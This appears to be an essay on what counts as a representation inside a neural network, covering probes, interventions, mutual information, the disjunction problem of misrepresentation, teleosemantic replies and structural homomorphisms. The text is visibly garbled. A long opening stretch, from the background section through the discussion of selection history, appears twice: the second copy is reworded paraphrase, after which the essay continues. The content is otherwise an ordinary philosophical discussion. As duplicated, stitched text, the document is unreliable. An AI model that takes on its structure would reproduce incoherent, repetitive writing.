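# What counts as a representation in a neural network: structural homomorphism, use and control

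## Background on activations, probes and error

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The numbers in those steps are not chosen by hand but adjusted by a training procedure, over many examples, until the outputs are right often enough. Researchers then have to look inside the trained network to learn how it works. They often report that the network "represents" something, such as the colour of an object, the location of a city, or the position on a game board.

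*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) points out that in machine learning, a representation is any internal encoding of data that a model can use for some operation. This definition works well for engineers. For philosophers of mind, a state must do more than track a feature of the world to be about that feature. It must also play the right kind of role in the system that contains it, and some fact must determine what it is about. Theories differ on which fact that is. According to informational theories, a state is about whatever correlates with it. According to teleosemantic theories, the state's function determines what it is about. Structural theories instead appeal to a structural homomorphism, a map from internal states to things in the world that preserves the relations among them. The informational answer is the simplest and the closest to everyday practice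 in machine learning, but it fails in a way that every rival theory has to address.

### Activations, probes and interventions

The units of a network come in layers. A unit takes the numbers that the previous layer puts out, multiplies each by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple non-linear function:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The number $a$ is the unit's activation for that input. The layers between input and output go by the name of hidden layers.

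Suppose a hidden layer has three units, and a certain photograph gives them the activations 0.2, 1.5 and 0. That list is the layer's activation vector, and one can plot it as a point in a space with three axes. Real layers can have thousands of units, so their activation spaces have thousands of axes, but every input still corresponds to a point. When a network maps images to vectors, according to *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025), distances, angles and clusters in the space correspond to relations of meaning, so the points for two photographs of horses would tend to be closer together than those for a horse and a lorry. A concept need not have its own unit. On one influential picture, which *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) credits with unifying several methods, each concept $c$ has a vector $e(c)$, and the activation vector for an input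 is the sum $\sum_i e(c_i)$ over the concepts it captures. One then looks in a layer for a direction that involves many units.

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a property of the input from a network's activations. They run many inputs through the network, save the activation vector $h$ for each, label it with the property, and fit a formula such as $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $p$ is the estimated probability that the input has the property. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced the linear version on two image-recognition networks, Inception v3 and ResNet-50. A probe can also recover "right" from a language model's activations on a sentence such as "the watch is to the right of the radio". *Linear Spatial World Models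 Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with 10,000 sentences and four relations (above, below, left, right), and found consistently high accuracy in the layers above the third. High accuracy shows that the property can be read from the activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the probing work of 2016 to 2019 as a rich catalogue of the information present in activations, but they urge care in drawing conclusions from its presence, because a probe may read something that merely accompanies the intended property.

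In an intervention, researchers change an activation and record how the later layers and the output respond. A common method adds a multiple of a direction $w$ to the activation vector $h$, giving $h + \alpha w$. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that $w$ can come directly from a probe. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* gives the example of Templeton and colleagues, who found a component for the Golden Gate Bridge and increased its activation, after which the network's output kept returning to the bridge.

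### Vehicle, content and target

Suppose a network that sorts photographs of animals is given a picture of a cow at night, and a unit that normally responds to horses has a high activation. The vehicle is the state that does the representing, here that unit's activation. The content is what the vehicle represents, here "there is a horse", and it determines what must be true for the state to be accurate. The target is what the representation applies to on this occasion, here the animal in the photograph. Because that animal is a cow, the content does not fit the target, which makes this a misrepresentation.

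Vehicles can be hard to identify, even with a definition in hand. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) suggests vectors or directions in activation space as the likely vehicles in AI models. It treats what gives a vehicle its content, such as its relation to inputs or to outputs, as a further question. The content can be a property, such as being a horse, or a whole fact, such as Paris being the capital of France. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), single neurons and even sets of neurons will not generally serve as vehicles, and the philosopher Nicholas Shea has suggested something like sets of points in the state space of a group of neurons. The "horse" unit is therefore a simplification, and the argument about error works equally well with a direction in its place.

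Most theorists treat the possibility of misrepresentation as central to representation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes it one of three conditions on a representation, alongside information and use: "To be able to represent, you must be able to misrepresent." One reason is that misrepresentation can help explain a network's errors. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a hypothetical network that compares shapes. Its state for "the two shapes are the same" occurs on a pair that differ, and this misrepresentation is plausibly part of why the network gives the wrong label. By contrast, smoke in an unspoiled forest means fire only in the sense that, given the smoke, there was a fire, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains. Meaning of this kind cannot be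 false, unlike thoughts and sentences, which often are.

### The information criterion

The weakest criterion in use holds that a state represents whatever it carries information about. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, describes this criterion as holding that an internal state represents a feature of the world if it statistically depends on that feature and the dependence is not spurious. The information may be useless to the system and may have no effect on what the system does.

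The standard measure of such dependence is mutual information. Let $X$ be a feature of the world and $R$ the internal state. Then

$$I(X;R) = \sum_{x,r} p(x,r)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,r)}{p(x)\,p(r)}$$

The fraction compares how often a value of $X$ and a value of $R$ occur together with how often they would if $X$ and $R$ were independent. $I(X;R)$ is the average amount by which knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the feature. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Mutual information is zero when $X$ and $R$ are independent and positive otherwise, so the criterion is $I(X;R) > 0$.

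Many things pass this test. The activations of a hidden layer are a function of the input, so they carry information about the input unless that function is constant. This is true even of an untrained network with random weights. A person's heart rate goes up with excitement, so by this test it represents excitement. The number of rings in a tree stump depends on the tree's age. A severe drought may leave the tree a ring or two short, but the number still depends on age, which is all the test requires. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science finds the tree case awkward because an onlooker can learn the age from the rings, but nothing in the tree itself uses them.

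The formula is also symmetrical. Swapping $X$ and $R$ does not change the value, so if the rings represent the age, the age also represents the rings. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it is widely accepted that a theory must not let "A represents B" imply "B represents A". Many theorists have avoided this problem by requiring that the feature cause the state, but all the examples above would still count as representations.

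The criterion is still useful. Baker and colleagues point out that it lets computer scientists compare encodings by whether they keep everything the task requires and nothing else, without first arguing over whether the encodings count as representations. The problems arise when we ask exactly what a state represents and whether the state is wrong.

### The problem of error

By the information criterion, the unit that responds to horses represents horses, because its activation depends on their presence. The unit also fires, meaning that it gives a high activation, when shown a photograph of a cow at night. Calling this a mistake requires the unit's content to be "horse" and nothing else. But the criterion assigns content by correlation, and the unit's firing correlates with cows at night as well as with horses, so its content must be "horse or cow at night". The photograph does show a horse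 or a cow at night, so the unit was right. The same reasoning applies to any other apparent error. Whatever made the unit fire becomes part of its content, so by this criterion the state is never wrong.

Suppose a set of 100 photographs contains 40 of horses, 10 of cows at night and 50 of other scenes, and a unit fires for every photograph in the first two groups and for nothing else. The unit fires half the time, so its activation holds one bit. Its mutual information with "horse" is about 0.61 bits, because it sometimes fires without a horse, while its mutual information with "horse or cow at night" is the full 1 bit. A researcher who assigned to each unit the content with the highest mutual information would therefore choose the disjunction over "horse".

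Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor did the most to give the problem its philosophical form. Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) based a theory of content on the mathematical theory of information, and he also used a state's function to separate the causes that fix its content from the rest. In a 1984 paper, Fodor posed the best-known version of the problem, which he called "the disjunction problem". Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, raises it against what he calls the basic formula of informational theories, that a symbol expresses a property if it is a law that the property causes the symbol. His example is a symbol caused both by horses and by cows that look like horses. Under the formula, the symbol's meaning covers everything that causes it, so error is impossible by definition. He adds that the problem also arises without error. The thought that platypuses are not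 mammals may cause a thought about cows. This is not a mistake, but the formula would make the cow-thought mean "cow or platypus-thought".

One obvious repair is to count only what causes the state under normal conditions. Cows don't activate the unit in good light, so they are not part of its content. Dennis Stampe proposed something similar in 1977, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects the objections, several of them Fodor's. If only horses in good light count, the content might as well be "horse in good light". It is also unclear why a state that means "horse" by day should still mean it at night, when different things cause it. Even in good light, both the horse and a pattern on the retina, or in the pixels, cause the state, so normal conditions don't explain why the content is the horse rather than the pattern. And if scientists choose the conditions, according to the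 Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the theory describes what the state represents for them rather than for the system.

Fodor's own solution relies on a dependence between causes. Cows at night cause the "horse" state only because horses do. If horses stopped causing it, cows at night would stop too, but horses could still cause it even if cows at night did not. The idea is ingenious and looks testable in a network. But Boghossian argues that the dependence can hold only if there is some possible situation in which only horses cause the state, and Fodor had criticized his rivals for relying on such situations.

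### The same problem inside a network

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* (johnswentworth and Petersen, 2025), a dialogue on the online forum LessWrong, describes how misrepresentation causes problems for interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks. Suppose a network that removes noise from images contains an activation vector for horses, and a noisy picture of a cow at night activates it, so the network fills in a horse. A researcher who searches for a vector that is active if and only if a horse is present will not find this one. A researcher who does find it will see that it responds to horses and some cows, and may conclude that it stands for a mix of unrelated things, when it stands for horses and is sometimes activated by mistake. Correlational methods cannot distinguish these two cases.

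They suggest using the history of optimisation to account for misrepresentation. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but pumping is the heart's function because it helped ancestral animals survive, and a heart that stops is failing to perform that function. Similarly, training may have shaped an activation vector to be active exactly when horses are present. That would be its function even if training did the job imperfectly, and activating for a cow would be a malfunction. To learn what a vector represents, one would then study what training selected it for as well as what it does now. johnswentworth says he does not necessarily think this is the right approach, only that it addresses misrepresentation.

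The weak point of appealing to selection history is that it may not determine what a detector represents. One commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* supposes that no cow at night ever came up in the period of selection. Then nothing selected against responding to one, and the history fits a broken horse detector and a working detector of horses-or-night-cows equally well. Fodor had made much the same complaint about evolutionary function, that it is indeterminate where the disjunction problem arises. In a network, if the training set contained night cows labelled "cow", training penalized firing for them, which gives a basis for calling that firing an error. If it contained none, the history provides no such basis. The commenter suggests looking to future selection instead (a friend points out the horns, and the response dies away), but that would make what the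 detector represents now depend on what happens later.

Another commenter doubts that the parts of a network have functions of this kind, because training rewards the output of the whole network. A network could recognise objects perfectly with components for "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", if it had enough of them and combined them properly. This seems to me the more serious worry for inferring what single units represent, although it doesn't apply to the function of the network as a whole.

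## Background on activations, probes and error

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure sets the numbers in those steps automatically rather than by hand, adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are right often enough. Researchers therefore have to look inside the trained network to learn how it works. They often report that the network "represents" something, such as the colour of an object, the location of a city or the position on a game board.

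Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that machine learning uses "representation" loosely, for any internal encoding of data that a model can use for some operation. That definition is enough for engineers, but philosophers of mind require more than a state that tracks a feature of the world. For the state to be about that feature, it must also play the right kind of role in the system that contains it, and some fact must settle what it is about. Theories differ on which fact that is. In informational theories, it is what the state correlates with. In teleosemantic theories (from the Greek *telos*, purpose), it is the state's function. In structural theories, it is a structural homomorphism, a map from internal states to things in the world that preserves the relations among them. The informational answer is the simplest and the closest to everyday practice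 in machine learning, but it fails because of a problem that every rival theory also has to deal with.

### Activations, probes and interventions

The units of a network come in layers. A unit takes the numbers that the previous layer puts out, multiplies each by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple non-linear function:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

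The number $a$ is the unit's activation for that input. The layers between input and output go by the name of hidden layers.

Suppose a hidden layer has three units, and a certain photograph gives them the activations 0.2, 1.5 and 0. That list is the layer's activation vector, and it can be plotted as a point in a space with three axes. Real layers can have thousands of units, and the activation space has one axis for each. Every possible input corresponds to a point in this space. When a network maps images to vectors, according to *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025), distances, angles and clusters in the space correspond to relations of meaning, so two photographs of horses would tend to be closer to each other than a horse and a lorry. On one influential picture, which *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) credits with unifying several methods,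 each concept $c$ has a vector $e(c)$, and the activation vector for an input is the sum $\sum_i e(c_i)$ over the concepts it captures. One therefore looks for a concept as a direction involving many units, since it need not have a unit of its own.

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a property of the input from a network's activations. They run many inputs through the network, save the activation vector $h$ for each, and label it with the property of interest. They then fit a formula such as $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $p$ is the estimated probability that the input has the property. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on two image-recognition networks, Inception v3 and ResNet-50. Probes also work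 on text. For example, when a language model is given the sentence "the watch is to the right of the radio", a probe can recover "right" from its activations. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with 10,000 sentences and four relations (above, below, left, right), and found consistently high accuracy in the layers above the third. High accuracy shows that the property can be read from the activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the probing work of 2016 to 2019 as a rich catalogue of the information present in activations. They urge care in drawing conclusions from its presence, since a probe may read something that merely accompanies the intended property.

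In an intervention, researchers change an activation and record how the later layers and the output respond. A common method adds a multiple of a direction $w$ to the activation vector $h$, giving $h + \alpha w$. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that $w$ can come directly from a probe. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* gives an example in which Templeton and colleagues found a component for the Golden Gate Bridge and strengthened it, and the network's output kept returning to the bridge.

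### Vehicle, content and target

Suppose a network that sorts photographs of animals is given a picture of a cow at night, and a unit that normally responds to horses has a high activation. The vehicle is the state that does the representing, here that unit's activation. The content is what the vehicle represents, here "there is a horse", and it determines what must be true for the state to be accurate. The target is what the representation applies to on this occasion, here the animal in the photograph. Because that animal is a cow, the content does not fit the target, and the state misrepresents it.

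Vehicles are easier to define than to pick out. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives a vector or a direction in activation space as examples for AI models. It treats what gives a vehicle its content as a further question, with relations to inputs or to outputs as possible answers. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), neither single neurons nor sets of neurons will generally serve as vehicles, and the philosopher Nicholas Shea has suggested something like sets of points in the state space of a group of neurons. The "horse" unit is therefore a convenient simplification. The argument about error doesn't depend on it, and a direction could replace it throughout.

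Most theorists treat misrepresentation as central to representation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists being able to misrepresent as one of three conditions on a representation, along with information and use. One reason misrepresentation matters is that it can help explain a network's mistakes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a hypothetical network that compares shapes. When two shapes differ but the network is in the state that represents them as the same, it gives the wrong label, plausibly in part because of the misrepresentation. The possibility of error also distinguishes thoughts and sentences from natural signs such as smoke. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains, smoke in an unspoiled forest means fire only in the sense that, given the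 smoke, there was a fire. That kind of meaning cannot be false in the way that thoughts and sentences often are.

### The information criterion

The weakest criterion in use is that a state represents whatever it carries information about. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review spanning philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, gives this version: an internal state represents a feature of the world if it statistically depends on that feature and the dependence is not spurious. A state can meet this criterion even if the information is useless to the system and has no effect on anything the system does.

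The standard measure of such dependence is mutual information. Let $X$ be a feature of the world and $R$ the internal state. Then

$$I(X;R) = \sum_{x,r} p(x,r)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,r)}{p(x)\,p(r)}$$

The fraction is how often a value of $X$ and a value of $R$ occur together, divided by how often they would if $X$ and $R$ were independent. The mutual information $I(X;R)$ is the average amount by which knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the feature. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Mutual information is zero when $X$ and $R$ are independent and positive otherwise, so the criterion is $I(X;R) > 0$.

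Many things pass this test. A hidden layer's activations are a function of the input, so they carry information about the input unless that function is constant. This is true even of an untrained network with random weights. A person's heart rate rises with excitement, so by this test it represents excitement. The number of rings in a tree stump depends on the tree's age. A severe drought may leave the tree a ring or two short, but the number still depends on age, which is all the test requires. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats the tree case as awkward because an onlooker can learn the age from the rings, but nothing in the tree reads them.

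The formula is also symmetrical in $X$ and $R$, so if the rings represent the age, the age also represents the rings. Causal theorists avoid this unwanted result by requiring that the feature cause the state, but all the examples above would still count as representations.

The criterion is still useful. Baker and colleagues point out that it lets computer scientists compare encodings by whether they keep everything the task requires and nothing else, without first arguing over whether either encoding counts as a representation. Difficulties arise when we ask exactly what a state represents and whether it is wrong.

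### The problem of error

Under the information criterion, a state can never be wrong, as the unit that responds to horses shows. Its activation depends on the presence of horses, so by this criterion it represents horses. The unit also gives a high activation for a photograph of a cow at night. This counts as a mistake only if the unit's content is "horse" and nothing else. But the criterion assigns content by correlation, and the unit's activation correlates with cows at night just as it does with horses. Its content must therefore be "horse or cow at night", which is true of the photograph, so the high activation was correct. The same reasoning applies to any other apparent error, because whatever activates the unit becomes part of its content.

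The disjunction even has higher mutual information with the unit's activation than "horse" does. Suppose an invented set of 100 photographs has 40 horses, 10 cows at night and 50 other scenes, and the unit fires only for the first two groups. It fires half the time, so its activation holds one bit. Its mutual information with "horse" is about 0.61 bits, because it sometimes fires without a horse. Its mutual information with "horse or cow at night" is the full 1 bit. A researcher who gave each unit the content with the highest mutual information would always choose the disjunction.

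Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor are chiefly responsible for the philosophical form of the problem. Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) built a theory of content on the mathematical theory of information, and he also used a state's function to separate the causes that fix its content from the rest. In a 1984 paper, Fodor gave the problem its best-known form, "the disjunction problem". Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content* raises it against what he calls the basic formula of informational theories, that a symbol expresses a property if it is a law that the property causes the symbol. In his example, a horse and a cow that looks like a horse cause the same symbol. Under the formula, the symbol's meaning covers everything that causes it, so error is impossible by definition. He adds that the problem also arises without error. A thought about platypuses may cause a thought about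 cows, and the formula would then make the second thought mean "cow or platypus-thought".

One proposed fix is to count only what causes the state under normal conditions. Cows don't activate the unit in good light, so they aren't part of its content. Dennis Stampe proposed something similar in 1977, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects the objections, several of them Fodor's. If only horses in good light count, the content might as well be "horse in good light". It is also unclear why a state that means "horse" by day should still mean it at night, when different things cause it. Another problem is who chooses the conditions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that if scientists choose them, the theory describes what the state represents for the scientists, but the question was what it represents for the system.

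Fodor's own solution was that one causal link depends on the other. Cows at night cause the "horse" state only because horses do. If horses stopped causing it, cows at night would stop too, but horses would still cause it even if cows at night did not. Boghossian argues that this dependence can hold only if there is a possible situation in which horses alone cause the state, and Fodor had criticized his rivals for relying on such situations.

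### The same problem inside a network

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* (johnswentworth and Petersen, 2025), a dialogue on the online forum LessWrong, describes how misrepresentation can mislead interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks. Suppose a network that removes noise from images contains an activation vector that represents horses, and a noisy picture of a cow at night activates it, so the network fills in a horse. A researcher searching for a vector that is active if and only if a horse is present will miss this one. A researcher who does find it will see that it responds to horses and some cows, and may conclude that it represents a mixture of things, when it represents horses and is sometimes activated by mistake. Correlational methods cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

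The dialogue explores using the history of optimisation to explain misrepresentation. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but pumping is their function because it helped ancestral animals survive, so a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning. Similarly, training may have shaped an activation vector to be active exactly when horses are present. That would be the vector's function even if training shaped it imperfectly, and activating for a cow would be a malfunction. To learn what a vector represents, one would then study what training selected it for as well as what it does now. johnswentworth adds that he does not necessarily think this approach is right, only that it does address misrepresentation.

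A history of selection can leave it unsettled what a detector represents. One commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* supposes that no cow at night ever came up during the period of selection. Nothing then selected against responding to one, so the history fits a broken horse detector and a working detector of horses-or-night-cows equally well. In a network, there is a fairly definite basis for calling the response to night cows an error if the training set contained them with the label "cow", because firing for them then tended to reduce accuracy. Without such examples, the training history doesn't settle whether the response is an error. The commenter suggests looking to future selection instead, as when a friend points out the horns and the response dies away, but this makes what the detector represents today depend on what happens tomorrow.

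Another commenter doubts that the parts of a network have functions of this kind, because training rewards the output of the whole network. A network could recognise objects perfectly with components for "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", as long as it had enough of them and combined them properly. This is a serious problem for attempts to identify what single units represent, but it does not cast doubt on the function of the network as a whole.

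Another reply is that the firing for the cow is a mistake if and only if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a flashlight would reveal. On this view, an observer who gives even odds on brown fur and black-and-white spots has a state that means "horse or cow at night". An observer who confidently expects a horse and then sees a cow was wrong in an objective, physical sense. This settles cases that history leaves open, but only for systems that predict and check. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, hold a related view and accept this consequence. A network whose signals run only from input to output may classify faces by age and have learned only to detect wrinkles. On their view, if someone paints wrinkles on a young face and the network outputs "old", it has made no mistake from its own perspective.

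Predictions also have content. If that content is whatever correlates with the predicting state, "brown fur" can become "brown fur or spots at night", and the error disappears again. The reply therefore requires a physical comparison between the expected input and the actual one. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya simulate a small circuit that makes this comparison. Its salt unit is linked to the pair "tasting" and "salty", and if "tasting" occurs without "salty", error units become active and inhibit the salt unit.

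Another commenter argues that a correspondence doesn't have to be perfect. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse at night is still right about where the animal is and that it looks like a horse. A child's idea of Santa Claus is right about the red clothes and the presents but wrong about his existence. The commenter proposes that a representation is a correspondence, possibly a loose one, that some optimisation process has produced. Requiring optimisation excludes accidental matches, such as a murder mystery that happens to match a real murder. There must be some limit to how loose the match can be, since a child who puts Santa in the desert and gives him a venomous stinger is describing a scorpion under the wrong name, but the commenter does not say where it is. The proposal also has little to offer for a single unit, because its activation is one number, with no parts that could be separately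 right or wrong.

Researchers also have to exclude more mundane possibilities when a state they have labelled "cat" fires for raccoons too. The tool that isolated the state may be at fault, or later layers may correct the error before it reaches the output.

### Information, usable information, used information

Baker and colleagues sort the ways scientists talk about representation into three levels, and the information criterion is Level 1. They use the example of prism glasses that flip the image entering the eye to show that this criterion can't identify errors. A new wearer reaches left for an object on the right, and we want to say that the visual system has misplaced it. But the wearer's internal states carry exactly as much information about the scene as anyone else's.

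Level 2 adds that the information must be potentially useful, which can mean that it bears on the system's goals, that it is in a format later processing could read, or both. Signals from the retina already carry the information that a certain object is in view, but only a complicated decoder could extract it. Later visual areas put this information in a form that a linear decoder can read. Their contribution is hard to explain at Level 1, because processing can preserve or lose information but never add any. Level 2 explains it as an increase in usable information. Level 2 also allows for error. Suppose that a brain area responds the same way to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. At Level 1, it represents "face or outlet". At Level 2, if its task is to find other people, its response to an outlet is a misrepresentation. However, the researcher has supplied the task, and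 Level 2 provides no way to settle a disagreement about what the task is.

At Level 3, a state counts as a representation only if the system uses it. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is drifting, many of its neural states carry potentially useful information about the motion of single dots or clusters, but only some of them contribute to the decision and so qualify. The natural way to test for use is to intervene. Electrical stimulation of the brain's fusiform face area produces face-like percepts, and damage there impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. For a language model, the corresponding evidence is that changing the state changes the output in a predictable way. An error at this level is a state whose effects would have suited a situation other than the actual one, as when a hand closes to grasp an object that isn't there.

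Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, and each is useful. A foreign phrase that someone has learned by sound guides almost nothing they do until they learn what it means, so Level 3 does not cover it, but Level 2 can explain why it was worth storing. Causal evidence alone also does not settle content. Researchers have known for decades that small dark moving spots activate cells in a frog's optic tectum and that these cells mediate the strike at prey, but they still disagree over whether the content is closer to "frog food" or to "small moving object".

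## Structural homomorphism and why it is too easy to find

The content of the frog's cells is still disputed partly because the only evidence is one kind of state and the things that activate it. Structural theories are instead based on a whole set of states and the relations among them. A single dot on a sheet of paper could stand for any town, but fifty dots whose spacing matches that of fifty towns look like a map of those towns and no others. Proponents hope that a rich enough pattern will fit only one thing in the world, so that the fit determines the content. Fit can be defined in one line of algebra, but far too many things satisfy the definition.

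### Homomorphism, isomorphism and looser matches

Let $A$ be a set of things in the world with a relation $R$ among them, and let $B$ be a set of internal states with a relation $S$. A map $h$ that assigns a state in $B$ to each thing in $A$ is a homomorphism if, for all $x$ and $y$ in $A$,

$$R(x,y) \Rightarrow S(h(x),h(y))$$

In words, whenever two things stand in the relation $R$, their states stand in the relation $S$. The same definition covers relations among three or more things, and several relations at once if each has a counterpart among the states. Some theorists instead map the states to the things.

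An isomorphism is stricter. It pairs the members of $A$ and $B$ one to one with none left over, and two states stand in $S$ if and only if the things they are paired with stand in $R$. Newman (1928) defines sameness of structure this way in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*. His example is a random collection of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two acquaintances, the drawing has the same structure as the group. The dots and lines don't have to resemble people or acquaintance, because only the pattern has to match.

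Newman's other example, the London Underground, shows what a homomorphism can leave out. A full plan would include every passage and hall, while the familiar map has one dot per station. The map preserves the relation "is the same as, or connects directly to", because two connecting passages either belong to one station and share a dot, or belong to neighbouring stations whose dots are joined by a line. But nobody could use the map to find the way from a ticket hall to a platform.

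Matches can be looser still if they are partial or approximate. A partial match covers only some of the things or relations; for example, the Underground map preserves connections but not distances. An approximate match preserves a relation in most cases, or within a margin of error. Matches in trained networks are rarely better than this, so a usable theory has to allow both kinds, but allowing either makes a match easier to find.

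### Four places on a road

Suppose that a network guides a walker along a straight road, and that one of its units has activations of 0.10, 0.32, 0.51 and 0.93 at the places 0, 1, 2 and 4 km from the start. The numbers are invented. Four places give six distances:

| Places | Distance on the road | Difference in activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km and 2 km | 1 km | 0.19 |
| 0 km and 1 km | 1 km | 0.22 |
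| 0 km and 2 km | 2 km | 0.41 |
| 2 km and 4 km | 2 km | 0.42 |
| 1 km and 4 km | 3 km | 0.61 |
| 0 km and 4 km | 4 km | 0.83 |

The six distances form fifteen pairs. In thirteen pairs, one distance on the road is shorter than the other, and the corresponding difference in activation is smaller too. In the other two pairs, the road distances are equal (1 km and 1 km, 2 km and 2 km), but the differences in activation are not. The unit thus preserves "closer together than", but it preserves "equally far apart" only approximately, if we ignore discrepancies below, say, 0.05. The formula $h(w) = 0.10 + 0.21w$, where $w$ is the number of kilometres, gives every activation to within 0.01.

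Suppose a unit is dead, with an activation of 0.50 everywhere. All six differences are zero, so it is still true that a shorter distance on the road never corresponds to a larger difference in activation. The Underground map has the same weakness. If the whole system is shrunk to one dot, any two connected passages still have dots that are "the same or connected". In general, a constant map, which sends everything to a single state $c$, satisfies the bare definition whenever $S(c,c)$ holds.

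For the road, it is enough to require that a shorter distance become a strictly smaller difference. The dead unit fails, since zero is not less than zero. A more general remedy is to borrow the two-way arrow from the definition of isomorphism:

$$R(x,y) \Leftrightarrow S(h(x),h(y))$$

Under a constant map, $S(c,c)$ either holds or does not, so $R$ would have to hold between every pair of things or between none. Any relation that holds between some pairs but not others therefore rules out the constant map. The first unit passes this test if "smaller" means smaller by more than 0.05.

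The two-way arrow also excludes the Underground map, because two passages at opposite ends of a station share a dot without connecting directly. To include such maps, we have to say which things must have different states. A passenger choosing a train needs different states for different stations, while an engineer repairing the ventilation needs them for different passages. The definition of a homomorphism leaves that choice open. Adding a requirement that different things have different states to the one-way arrow would not help much, since a relation $S$ that holds between all states would still satisfy the arrow.

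### When the world changes

A map of a road is static, but the walker moves. In the dynamic version of the idea, updating the internal state mirrors the change in the world. Let $w$ be the state of the world and $a$ an action or event. The function $f$ gives the next state of the world, and $g$ gives the next internal state. Then $h$ is a dynamic homomorphism if

$$h(f(w,a)) = g(h(w),a)$$

The left side is the internal state that corresponds to the situation after the world changes. The right side is the internal state we get by updating the one that corresponds to the old situation. These two internal states must be the same.

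On the road, walking $a$ kilometres changes the position from $w$ to $w+a$. Suppose that the network adds $0.21a$ to the unit's activation. With $h(w) = 0.10 + 0.21w$,

$$h(w+a) = 0.10 + 0.21(w+a) = h(w) + 0.21a$$

so the equation holds exactly. If the walker sets out with an activation of 0.10 and covers 1 km, 1 km and 2 km, the activation goes to 0.31, 0.52 and 0.94. Each value is 0.01 away from the activation in the table, so the network can keep track of the place in fog. It could also run $g$ on steps the walker has not taken yet, and so find out where they would lead.

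The dynamic equation looks much more demanding than the static one, but this depends on where $g$ comes from. A dead unit satisfies it with a $g$ that leaves 0.50 alone. Worse, any $h$ that gives different situations different states satisfies it with the right choice of $g$. Define

$$g(r,a) = h(f(h^{-1}(r),a))$$

which means: look up the situation that goes with state $r$, let the world change, and look up the new state. Putting $h(w)$ in place of $r$ gives the equation at once. The equation becomes a real test only if $g$ is the update that the network itself carries out.

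### From surrogates to functioning homomorphisms

Swoyer (1991), in *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning*, argues that many seemingly different types of representation are kinds of one relation, which depends on a structure shared by the representation and the thing it represents. He values this shared structure because it lets us draw conclusions about the thing by reasoning about the representation. For example, one can estimate the distance from the 1 km mark to the 4 km mark by subtracting 0.32 from 0.93 and dividing by 0.21. This gives 2.9 km, close to the true 3 km, without measuring the distance directly.

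*Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation* (O'Brien and Opie, 2004) bases its theory on second-order resemblance, in which the relations among the vehicles mirror the relations among the objects. In first-order resemblance two things share a property, as a paint sample shares its colour with a wall. Second-order resemblance requires no shared physical property, so an activation could represent a distance of three kilometres without being that long. The theory therefore avoids a natural objection to any theory based on resemblance, that brains and computers look nothing like the world. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Stephen Palmer had applied the idea to mental representation in the 1970s. The match that second-order resemblance requires is usually weaker than an isomorphism.

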